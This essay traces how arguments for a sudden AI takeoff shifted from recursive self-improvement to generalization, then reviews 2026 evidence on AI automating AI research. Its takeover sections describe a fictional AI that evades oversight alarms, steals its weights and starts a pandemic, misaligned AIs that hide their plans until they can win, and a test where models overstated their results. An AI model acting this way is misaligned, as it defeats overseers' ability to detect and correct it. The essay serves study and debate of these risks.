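
Yudkowsky spends much of the reply defending the idea of general intelligence. Chollet had argued that no such thing exists, citing a theorem that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that the theorem hardly matters in a world with regularities, and he illustrated this with coin flips.

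Suppose a very simple program always gives heads a probability of 73%. A better one follows Laplace's rule of succession, which says that after M heads and N tails, the probability of heads on the next flip is

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

If the coin lands heads 7% of the time, the simple program will still predict 73%. After 7 heads and 93 tails, Laplace's rule gives 8/102, or about 8%. If the flips repeat heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles at about one in three for every flip, but a person soon sees the pattern and predicts each flip with near certainty. None of these methods works in every imaginable world, but a person does well in more real situations than Laplace's rule does, and Laplace's rule does well in more of them than the fixed 73% does.

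Yudkowsky made the same point about people and octopuses. People can walk on the Moon, although evolution never prepared them for it, because the Moon is enough like the Earth that learning from experience still works there.

The coin example is a good answer to Chollet's theorem. It shows that one system can be more general than another, but it doesn't show that generality increases suddenly. If anything, a scale with many intermediate levels makes a gradual increase easier to imagine.

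### What outsiders noticed

In *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* (2020), Martin wrote that people talked less about recursive self-improvement than they used to, because the success of machine learning had made it seem less necessary for producing an AI far superior to humans.

He also responded to a broader charge by the philosopher William MacAskill, who had said in an interview that many of the most prominent people no longer made Bostrom's arguments about an explosion in a single system. MacAskill mentioned Christiano, who expected AI systems to gain power gradually while being somewhat misaligned. Martin agreed that a complete change of argument would be worrying, because it would suggest that the field was still confused about basic questions.

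Martin answered that the old argument had established a sufficient condition for very fast progress. Even Christiano thought that progress would probably have exploded by the time AI reached human level. People disagreed about the period before that point.

This is a better defense of the field than of any one person. Christiano's prominence doesn't show that Yudkowsky had changed his mind, and Martin's sufficient condition doesn't explain why Yudkowsky once expected a sudden start.

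### Tallinn's summary in 2021

In September 2021 Tallinn wrote a summary of Yudkowsky's position for him to correct. According to the summary, a self-improvement loop could produce the discontinuity, but so could "simply cranking up the parameters of an ML experiment". The parameters of a machine learning (ML) experiment include computing power and training time.

Yudkowsky and Tallinn came to call these two claims the fall and the slide. Four years after the reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky was still more confident about self-improvement than about a jump from scaling. He treated it as a "sure-thing" that an AI far enough above human ability could climb to superintelligence, but only as a "maybe" that scaling alone would bring large gains.

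He did connect the two. He thought that methods that scale easily would probably be the first to do interesting things, so they would also be the ones developers could most easily push to the point where self-improvement takes over.

In the same exchange he conceded that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" in the 2010s than the view he had defended against Hanson implied. As in 2017, he concluded that reality could be more extreme than his firmest predictions, not that those predictions had been wrong.

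### Soares's defense

Ngo had asked Yudkowsky that year why he had spent so much time on recursive self-improvement, and whether this was a sign of poor reasoning about AGI. Soares heard similar criticism from people at OpenAI and at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research. Soares and Rob Bensinger responded in 2022 with *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, which Bensinger wrote from Soares's outline and Soares edited.

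Their explanation is historical. Around 2008, they write, most people either ignored advanced AI or thought it would never get far beyond humans. Kurzweil expected computing power to keep growing at the same pace even after AI could contribute to the research. Hanson, as they describe him, thought that human power comes from culture and that a superintelligence couldn't outstrip the rest of humanity. The argument about recursive self-improvement was a reply to views like these. Its important conclusion was always that a sufficiently smart AI will quickly leave humans far behind, not that we should expect seed AI.

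Soares also makes several concessions in the post. He believes that seed AI was one of Yudkowsky's top guesses before deep learning succeeded. In 2003 neither neural networks nor anything else worked well, so it seemed likely that researchers would have to understand intelligence before they could build it. Anyone who did understand it could write a small, clean program and let it take over the hard work of improving itself. Instead, fairly crude methods produced a lot of intelligence without researchers ever gaining much understanding of it. Soares says the big update of the decade was that people might "fumble their way" to an AI that can do extraordinary things before it has improved itself much.

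Soares accepts that MIRI's staff were slow to recognize how far deep learning might go and deserve less credit as forecasters for it, especially compared with people like Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. He remembers thinking in January 2015 that deep learning had a 10% to 40% chance of leading all the way to AGI. He says that after AlphaGo, he and Yudkowsky changed their estimates more than some of their colleagues did.

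He doesn't concede that the argument was wrong. He calls recursive self-improvement "a super conservative argument" for the claim that AI would far exceed humans. In his view, AlphaZero confirmed that the argument was conservative by exceeding humans without recursive self-improvement. He also thought there was still a decent chance that self-improvement would play an important early role, if people used the first general systems to improve those systems' own design.

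"Conservative" here means that self-improvement would eventually take AI far beyond people even if nothing else did. A faster route doesn't refute an argument of this kind, but it doesn't confirm it either. AlphaZero's success at board games is evidence that AI can pass human ability quickly, but it is hardly evidence that AI systems can improve AI with growing returns.

Yudkowsky's 2008 argument also went beyond the claim that AI would eventually surpass people. He said it would probably do so in a sudden leap and within a single project, and those are the parts Hanson disputed.

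### Christiano's reply and Soares's admission

In the comments, Christiano disputed the description of Hanson. He wrote that Hanson seemed to agree strongly that AI would improve AI, but differed about how fast and how concentrated the process would be. Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) imagines a world of brain emulations, which are software copies of human brains. Christiano recalled that in the book, AI systems more alien than emulations appear within a few years of the first emulations and can double their own productivity in a few weeks. If this is right, arguing that self-improvement would eventually take AI far beyond humans did little to answer Hanson.

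Another participant answered that Yudkowsky's case for a concentrated takeoff had never depended only on self-improvement. It also rested on the claims that fairly simple algorithms can improve on human brains and that general intelligence is more than a collection of narrow modules. AlphaGo supported those claims, to the extent that a result in a board game can support them.

Christiano also doubted that Soares was treating self-improvement as only a minimum. Soares and Yudkowsky often dismissed alignment methods designed for AI that improves gradually through ordinary training. Christiano thought this would be strange if they gave even a 50% chance that ordinary training would drive the crucial improvements at the crucial time.

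Soares replied that he did not give it that much of a chance, but that his reasons weren't mainly about recursive self-improvement. He said natural selection had pushed humans past thresholds, and then a process that was neither natural selection nor recursive self-improvement had produced a great deal of further progress. He expected more shocks like that. Self-improvement would make such a shock larger but might not matter until after the most dangerous period.

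To explain the misunderstanding, he then guessed that "past-Eliezer and/or past-I were conflating" the threshold for self-improvement with other critical thresholds, perhaps because they hadn't explicitly tracked the difference. He apologized for it.

The texts partly support this guess. Yudkowsky named the human threshold separately in 2008, so he knew the difference. But he also expected an AI to become able to do AI theory around the time it could do roughly what people can, which left little practical reason to separate the two thresholds. The distinction became important once large neural networks made it plausible that an AI could pass the human threshold long before it understood its own design.

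Christiano thought Soares was making a more basic mistake. Soares described the change as a discovery that people could fumble their way to AGI, which treated it as a surprise about how AI happened to develop. Christiano didn't find it surprising, because he thought there had never been a good reason to expect AI to be so much better at AI research than at everything else.

### The dispute over the history

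One commenter wrote that Soares and Bensinger's post "somewhat" distorts the history. On the commenter's reading, the post presents self-improvement as a way of showing skeptics that AI would eventually surpass people, and leaves out that the institute had intended to build a seed AI. The commenter quoted the 2006 website and the 2011 "basement" talk as evidence of that intention.

Soares acknowledged in the post that his account might sound like revisionism and that he wasn't in the field at the time, having joined in 2013 or 2014. He denied that Yudkowsky had ever thought self-improvement was the only advantage a digital mind could have. *Hard Takeoff* supports him, since it lists other advantages.

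The website is weaker evidence against Soares than it looks. An institute might plan to build a clean, self-improving AI because it considers that the safest kind, without being sure that other people's AI would work the same way. It could also use self-improvement as an argument to persuade skeptics while raising money to build such a system. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a later discussion of the institute's strategy, a commenter makes a similar distinction between Yudkowsky's attempt to build a friendly AI and his efforts to draw attention to the risk.

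The 2011 talk is harder to explain this way, because in it Yudkowsky described how he thought events were likely to go. He also wrote in 2017 that most of his side of the 2008 debate had been about self-improvement. Together, these make it unlikely that self-improvement was mainly a debating point.

The commenter goes too far in one respect. Soares and Bensinger do say that Yudkowsky considered seed AI a leading possibility and gave it a good deal of probability. But they leave out that it was also the institute's stated goal, so a reader who knew only the post would think seed AI had been just a reasonable guess about the future.

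### From the footnote to the book

Soares published his account of the sharp left turn on June 15, 2022, and linked to the post about self-improvement. In his account, as in his reply to Christiano, he described a jump that didn't need self-improvement.

Yudkowsky's public statements in the following year also left out self-modification. In December 2022 he guessed on Twitter that scaling up ChatGPT would not be enough to produce AGI. In a TED talk in July 2023 he said that the companies scaling AI would at some point "cough out something that's smarter than humanity". His "wild guess" was that this would take zero to two more breakthroughs as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. In this forecast, human researchers make the breakthroughs.

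Yudkowsky and Soares brought the intelligence explosion back in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that people don't have to understand intelligence to "grow" machines smarter than themselves, so people might build superintelligence directly. But they add that the path to disaster "may be shorter, swifter". An AI good enough at AI research might help substantially in building a smarter one, which then works out how to build one smarter still. They write that an intelligence explosion is to be expected in that scenario.

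This process is closer to the one Good described in 1965 than to a program rewriting its own code, and it suits neural networks better.

The book's online supplement also includes a version of the generality threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares write that any of a dozen factors might be the "missing piece" that makes an AI pull away from other AIs, much as humans pulled away from other animals. Yudkowsky used almost the same image, a missing gear, in 2008.

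### Abandoned, demoted or kept as a backup?

Yudkowsky and Soares have clearly abandoned the plan to build a self-improving AI. The institute was raising money for it in 2006, and in 2025 the two proposed an international treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

Proponents have given the forecast of self-modification a smaller role in their argument. Self-reprogramming was the central event in Yudkowsky's 2011 account. By 2022 Soares thought some self-modification would probably happen, but his conclusion didn't depend on it, and in the book it is a possible shortcut. Yudkowsky's greater confidence in self-improvement in 2021 shows that this smaller role doesn't imply disbelief.

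Proponents have kept the self-modification argument, and "backup" reasonably describes its present role. If ordinary training never produced a dangerous general system, an AI that was merely very good at AI research might still lead to one. The argument also applies after a jump from generalization, since a system that had just acquired general thinking skills could use them for AI research.

### How openly did they change their minds?

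The proponents were mostly open about shifting their emphasis away from self-modification, contrary to the charge that they dropped it quietly. Yudkowsky announced the change twice in 2017 on the institute's website, and he conceded in 2021 that deep learning had not followed the picture he had argued for. Soares and Bensinger devoted a post to the subject, and Soares stated in the sharp left turn post that he did not mean recursive self-improvement.

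Both men were less clear about what had gone wrong. The admission that two thresholds had been treated as one appeared only in a reply to a comment, as a guess. Both tended to describe the failed seed AI forecast as a success because AI had advanced even faster than they expected. It had, but they had been wrong about the method, which was the reason they had given for expecting a jump.

They also gave fuller reasons for putting less weight on self-modification than for putting more on generality. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that the gap between humans and chimpanzees only lightly suggested a threshold and might be irrelevant to AI. In 2021 he drew a much firmer conclusion from the same gap, and in 2022 Soares used it as his main example of a jump without self-improvement. Neither the AlphaGo Zero essay nor the 2022 post on self-improvement contains new evidence about how that gap arose.

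## Does the case for a sudden jump survive without self-modification?

In the older argument, self-modification supported four conclusions: that AI could go far beyond human ability, that it would get there quickly, that one project would pull ahead of the others, and that the system's goals might change along the way. Proponents now treat self-modification as a backup, so generalization has to support these conclusions or the argument has to do without them.

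### What generalization can replace

Generalization can support the first conclusion, because a system that only roughly matched human thinking would still have the advantages of running on computers. The physicist David Deutsch saw no reason to single out AI when the world already has billions of humans. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, an older forum post, replies that speed, easy copying and the ability to coordinate on goals would be transformative on their own. A thousand copies of an AI as good as one skilled engineer, each running 50 times faster than a person, would do 50,000 engineer-years of work every year. That is more work rather than better thinking, but chess and Go programs show that AI doesn't have to stop at the human level of skill.

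Generalization can make progress sudden only if the shared core of thinking skills arrives abruptly or many fields need similar amounts of it. Even then, it explains a single jump but can't explain why progress would keep accelerating afterward.

Generalization is also a weak reason to expect one project to pull ahead. Suppose two projects follow the same curve, one of them three months behind. If ability doubles every year, the leader is always about 19% more capable. In the growth equation with r at 1.2, the lead also starts at about 19%, but it widens. When the second project is six months from the point where the equation gives infinite ability, the leader is 32 times as capable. With generalization, the second project finds the shared core three months later and catches up. The leader stays ahead only if it can do something decisive in those three months, or if it has a secret that others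 can't work out.

People disagree about what role a sudden change in goals played in the older argument. In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review in *Asterisk* of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Clara Collier writes that in 2006 Yudkowsky expected an AI's values to shift suddenly and drastically as it improved itself. Max Harms, who works at MIRI, writes in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that he doesn't remember this ever being the argument. He says the problem was that nobody knew how to write down the right values, or a process that would arrive at them.

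Generalization can replace a shift of this kind if Soares is right that abilities carry over to new situations and alignment doesn't. In the book, he and Yudkowsky also argue that an AI's goals may be strange from the start, without any shift, because developers grow it through training instead of designing it. Collier objects that today's models learn from human writing, and that when they have acted against people's interests, their motives haven't seemed especially alien. This dispute is about how training shapes goals, and it would be the same whether progress was sudden or gradual.

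### The criticisms of the 2025 book

Collier's main complaint is that the book mentions fast takeoff in only two sentences of the introduction and never defends it, though she thinks its argument depends on it. She takes the book's claim that humanity gets only one shot at aligning a superintelligence to assume that today's systems are too different from a superintelligence to teach us much about it.

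She adds that recent progress has been fast but has followed fairly predictable trends. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the ability of a "village idiot" and that of Einstein, but she thinks it has already spent plenty of time there.

Other reviewers noticed the same gap. The forum post *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* collects their comments and quotes MacAskill as saying that sudden, large leaps in intelligence "now look unlikely". He saw no good arguments for expecting highly discontinuous progress. He also thought the book skipped the crucial period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence, when people could use vast amounts of AI labor to align the next, slightly stronger generation, then use that generation to help align the one after it.

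MacAskill accepts much of the self-modification account but still doubts the jump. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, he wrote that once AI fully automates AI research, his best guess is three to five years' worth of progress in one year. He put the probability of a much larger software explosion at 10% to 20%.

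Scott Alexander, a blogger who recommended the book to general readers, thought the authors imagine a single AI that "wakes up" and becomes dangerous too fast for anyone to notice. The same collection quotes him saying he had argued with them and still didn't understand why they believed this. He could only point readers to the essay on the sharp left turn and the commentary around it. That doesn't help much, because the essay summarizes Soares's view without arguing for it.

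In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment, calls the book's view too "binary". He expects AI to pass the human level at different times in different skills, so there would be no single moment when it becomes superhuman. He also expects society to grow stronger in the meantime, as people use AI for defense and for research on controlling AI. He objects, too, that the binary view is hard to test. If all evidence from weaker systems comes from "before" AI becomes superhuman, no success in aligning them could count against the view.

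The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris states the missing step most precisely in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025). He roughly accepts that if anyone built superintelligence with current techniques, in a world like today's, everyone would die. Getting from there to the claim in the book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, requires a further premise. One candidate is that superintelligence will arrive in a world much like the present one, perhaps because weaker AI will have had little effect. Shlegeris made this argument himself before he started to change his mind about takeoff speeds. The other candidate is that the world will look very different by then, with powerful AI in use for years and researchers far more experienced, but that none of this will improve the outcome. He thinks the book relies on the second premise and barely defends it.

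A jump would directly support the first candidate. The second is compatible with gradual progress, but if progress is gradual, its defenders have to explain why years of experience with powerful AI wouldn't help.

### Harms's reply and Collier's correction

In the version of the review that Harms answered, Collier wrote that an intelligence explosion was "load-bearing for everything that follows". Harms disagreed. He thinks an explosion driven by self-improvement is at least somewhat likely, but says one of the most useful things he got from the book was seeing that the core arguments don't need one. He went through a summary of the book's main points and argued that none of them depends on how fast AI improves. Those points include that machines can surpass people, that training doesn't reliably produce the intended goals, and that nearly any AI will find power useful.

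He also said that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately wrote the book's takeover story around AIs that can't improve themselves much. In the story, vast superintelligence comes only well after humanity has lost control. The argument also doesn't require a single AI. Harms quotes Yudkowsky and Soares as saying they could have told a story with thousands of superhuman machines, all waiting for the right day to act.

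Harms also objected to treating "continuous" as meaning "slow". *AI 2027* extrapolated trends it treated as predictable and still predicted an intelligence explosion.

Collier replied in the comments that she had considered finer distinctions between an intelligence explosion, fast takeoff and discontinuity, but "went with the most extreme formulation, which I now agree is not accurate". She still stood by the narrower claim that the book's scenario makes sense only if there is a radical discontinuity between the first AGI and the systems before it. Her review now refers to fast takeoff, and she notes there that Yudkowsky says his arguments don't depend on that either, though she disagrees.

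The correction moves the dispute from self-modification to sudden jumps in general. Harms is right that the book's argument doesn't need recursive self-improvement, but his reply is a less complete answer to the corrected claim, because generalization could also produce a sudden jump.

### Does the book's own story contain a jump?

In the story, a developer called Galvanic sets its AI, Sable, to think for sixteen hours overnight, using a new method that lets it apply far more computing power to a problem. Sable reasons in long lists of numbers instead of English. During the night its ways of thinking change so much that Galvanic's alarms no longer detect dangerous thoughts, and it works out how to escape. According to Jakub Kraus, in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), it then steals a copy of its own weights, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a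 pandemic. It improves itself into a true superintelligence only after starting the pandemic.

Collier sees a discontinuity in that night, when Sable first realizes that it can update its own weights to gain skills and that it has a workable plan for getting around its training. One commenter replied that little of this is new within the story, since the book mentions AI models from 2024 that had already thought about avoiding retraining. The commenter argued that Sable is just the first one clever enough to succeed, and that any gradual story must also contain a first success. Human engineers had supplied three technical advances beforehand, and the commenter thought real models had sometimes gained as much in one generation. Even so, the commenter put the story at about the 80th percentile of strangeness, given current trends.

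Another commenter conceded to Collier that Sable's new mode of thinking raises its abilities and breaks the oversight at the same time, which might not happen in a more continuous story. But the commenter thought oversight could fail without any gain in ability. For example, if a model learned to use sarcasm, an overseer that didn't understand sarcasm might not notice that the meaning of the model's thoughts had changed.

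The story is closer to the generalization account than to the self-modification account. Sable does change its own weights, but one night of learning isn't a loop in which each improvement helps find the next. So the story supports Harms on self-improvement and Collier on discontinuity.

### A first real test without a jump

Yudkowsky gave a different defense in a comment on Barak's review. He said the important gap is between a period when people can observe failures and learn from them and a period when "failure kills the observer". Even if the transition is continuous, alignment that works in the first period still has to work in the second. He complained that readers keep mistaking this point for one about hard takeoffs, or about a single AI taking control.

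The book's online supplement illustrates the gap with a co-worker named Bob. Before making Bob dictator of a country, someone could test him as mock dictator of a town. But Bob might behave well there only because the townspeople could still beat him up and take away the job. Similarly, tests on an AI too weak to take over can't directly show what it would do if it could. Researchers could try to fool an AI into thinking it had a real opportunity, but they would be depending on an untested theory of how its mind works.

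The claim that capability will jump is separate from the claim that the first AI able to take over will also be the first to face a genuine choice about doing so. The second claim can be true however smoothly capability rises, just as a bridge carries its first ten-ton truck on a particular day even if traffic has been getting heavier by a kilogram at a time.

Joe Carlsmith's *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) makes the second claim more precise. He ties the "first critical try" to the first time AI has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning roughly that it could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. A single AI might have that advantage, or a group might have it only by acting together. Humans could also lose control to many AIs that seek power at around the same time without coordinating.

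A jump makes the single-AI case more likely, because one system may suddenly be far ahead of everyone who could oppose it. Carlsmith thinks people may be able to prevent that case altogether if capability stays widely distributed. The group case is harder to avoid, because people might need AI to defend against AI hackers, supervise other AI systems and run their armed forces. AI systems could then collectively become able to take over without any sudden gain in ability.

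Collier also argues that whether an AI can take over depends on the world around it as well as on its intelligence. Biologists told her that the kind of bioengineering in takeover stories would need many slow experiments. She therefore expects a wide range of ability levels at which AI exceeds human experts but can't defeat everyone, and she thinks much would depend on how people responded while AI was in that range.

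A first critical try isn't necessarily alarming. Carlsmith notes that a sip from a new bottle of water is a first critical try at finding out whether it contains deadly poison. People also landed on the Moon on the first attempt, after practicing in conditions that were similar enough and less dangerous. The fear about AI depends on the further claim that nothing people can safely practice on is similar enough.

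In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano had already accused Yudkowsky of switching between these claims. Christiano agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thought they could learn something about it from earlier experiments and failures. Harms also separates the two claims. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid that people have only one chance to deflect, even though everything they already know about spacecraft would be useful.

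### What people could learn if progress were gradual

A hypothetical series of models shows what a jump would change. Each number is a model's chance of success if it tried to take over.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual progress | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Jump after model 2 | 1% | 5% | 95% | – | – | – |

Suppose all the models are misaligned and each will try as soon as its chance of success reaches 20%. With gradual progress, model 3 tries and has an 80% chance of failing, and a failure would give people a very clear warning. With a jump, model 3 also tries but has only a 5% chance of failing.

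Now suppose the models won't act below 95%. With gradual progress, nothing happens until model 6, and people get no more warning of an attempt than they would after a jump. Gradual progress therefore helps only if some AI acts too early or people catch one planning to act later.

Barak doubts that AIs would be so patient. Model 3 could expect its developers to replace it, so waiting would make sense only if it cared about a later model's success. It would also have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. He expects many failures of growing size before any reach the scale of a takeover. If people ignored these failures, he says, humanity would have had many chances rather than one.

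A commenter on Barak's review described a harder case. Suppose AIs become able to hide their plans reliably at capability level 50 but can't take over until level 100. Researchers could study scheming AIs below 50, but their methods would have to work all the way up to 100. The AIs they could catch might also differ in important ways from the ones they couldn't. This problem would arise even if capability rose one point at a time.

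Concealment can also make smooth progress look like a jump. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months. If it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity, its best strategy is to keep quiet for a year. People would see a sudden catastrophe, even though the AI's underlying ability had grown smoothly.

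These arguments show that learning might fail under gradual progress, not that it will. One commenter replied to Yudkowsky that the period when mistakes are fatal may still resemble the earlier one in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Harms and others at MIRI say they consider current alignment work insufficient, not irrelevant. MacAskill asked in reply how anyone can be so sure of that, given that future work could include help from AI close to human level.

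According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI able to discover useful alignment techniques on its own would already be too intelligent and dangerous to trust. This argument doesn't require a sudden jump, but it requires that no AI be both useful enough for alignment research and safe enough to use. Kraus finds it hard to rule out that near-future systems will be both. He guesses that Yudkowsky and Soares assume a threshold like the one between chimpanzees and humans, past which methods that used to work suddenly fail. Without such a threshold, he writes, aligning AI step by step could remain valuable.

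Shlegeris had run into the same difficulty while arguing with Yudkowsky and others about Yudkowsky's "dragon story", a parable in which progress is gradual. He complained that they kept switching between saying something was true and saying it would be true even if progress were gradual. Evidence that AI capability might jump doesn't support the second claim.

### Which arguments need a capability jump?

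| Argument | Does it need a jump? |
|---|---|
| AI can go far beyond human ability | No |
| The first AI able to take over will be the first with a real choice about it | No |
| People will see no failed takeover attempt beforehand | Not if misaligned AIs hide their goals and wait |
| One AI or one project will overpower all the others | Yes, or a lead that keeps growing |
| Weaker AIs can't help to align stronger ones | Yes, unless any AI good enough to help is already too dangerous |
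| Alignment will almost certainly fail | Not strictly, but without a jump it needs strong evidence that earlier lessons won't carry over |
| Companies should go more slowly | No |

The last two rows account for much of the disagreement about the book. Collier says she would agree with a book arguing that there is an unacceptably high chance of everyone dying. Shlegeris would demand that AI developers show an extremely low probability of extinction, and MacAskill wants to slow an intelligence explosion down. None of these positions depends on a sudden jump. All three object to the claim that failure is nearly certain. Collier thinks that, without a discontinuity, this claim is perhaps plausible but not established.

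A jump from generalization would support that claim about as well as one from self-modification, because either could leave people facing an AI very different from any they had studied. But Yudkowsky and Soares would then have to defend the claim that AI training has a generality threshold, and their main evidence for this is still the comparison between humans and chimpanzees.

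## What do AI systems of 2025 and 2026 show about AI improving AI?

AI already improves AI in small, measurable ways. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind program built on a language model. It found algorithms that cut the time needed to train language models by 1%. In January 2026, a system called TTT-Discover produced low-level code for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, that ran more than 15% faster than the best human versions.

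A 1% saving helps very little in finding the next improvement. It is harder to tell how much the AI agents now working inside the leading companies contribute in total, and whether their contribution has grown smoothly.

### What the companies report

In its 2026 statement on recursive self-improvement, Anthropic reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, up from about 2.5 times at the end of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. If people type no more code than they did in 2021–2024, AI writes at least seven-eighths of the code now being added.

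An eightfold increase in code can produce a much smaller increase in research. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI doesn't help with the other half. In a standard economic model, the researcher's output then rises to the square root of eight, or 2.8, times what it was. Progress also depends on chips. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that the overall pace rises with roughly the 0.55 power of researchers' speed, so researchers working 2.8 times as fast would make overall progress about 1.8 times as fast.

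If half of the new code is padding, the same calculation gives a pace only about 1.5 times the old one. That much padding is possible, because in a trial METR ran in early 2025, programmers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-August the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run agents, and quotes the company's admission that it does "not yet know how to safely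 get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement).

Agents are much better at some AI research tasks than at others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI published in November. Without human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. According to The Rundown AI, a newsletter, people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since the company began counting in January 2025, but they had more computing power too, so agents may not account for the whole increase.

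According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, the documentation for Google's Gemini 4 Argon model lists both of its thresholds for automated AI research as not reached.

### How long a task can AI complete?

METR measures AI progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes skilled humans when the model completes it with a 50% success rate. *Automating AI Research* (2026), an issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, gives horizons of about 30 seconds for the best model of 2022, 4 minutes for 2023, 40 minutes for 2024, 6 hours for 2025 and 12 hours for early 2026.

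By November the old tasks had become too easy. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks, and open-ended ones with no simple right answer, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours. On coding and optimization, they usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. In January, METR (2026) had put the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023 and about 196 days over the whole record.

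A self-improvement loop should shorten the doubling time, but equal gains in task length may not be equally difficult. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. For AI, 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult than 2-minute ones, but above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Much of the apparent progress between 2023 and 2024 was in the easier range, between 2 and 30 minutes. If Fithian is right, a steady doubling time since then would mean that underlying ability has been improving somewhat faster than before.

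The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Models did worse on the tasks that required judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in *MIT Technology Review*, gives two examples. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

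Benchmark tasks are tidier than ordinary work, and Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this makes the trend badly misleading. Naam compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. In another comparison, the extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's was about 12 minutes.

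The gap is evidence that benchmarks overstate how much work a company can hand over to agents. But an 80% horizon is very sensitive to bad assignments. If a quarter of the tasks that researchers gave their agents were impossible as written, even a perfect agent would succeed only 75% of the time and would have no 80% horizon. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to the argument, along with the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead.

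### Can AI supply the ideas?

For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested whether models could invent a new training method. It gave two models a problem on which human researchers had recently made progress using a method the models had never seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they had already seen the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

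*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Peter Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two high-quality unpublished papers, so no model could have read the answers. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power to investigate each question. They did all the engineering without human help, but the original papers' authors graded the agents' two papers and rejected both. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the two cases, points out that most earlier tests covered only narrow tasks with easily checked answers, which left out much of what AI researchers do.

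Two papers and one training problem are a very small sample, and both studies used models that are no longer the newest. Still, their results agree with METR's. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

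### How much faster is progress?

AI can speed up research a great deal without having the best ideas, because most research work isn't coming up with ideas. The best available estimate of the total effect comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal records, including data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, and held about fifteen interviews.

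METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores were rising about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers were included, the figure was only 1.4.

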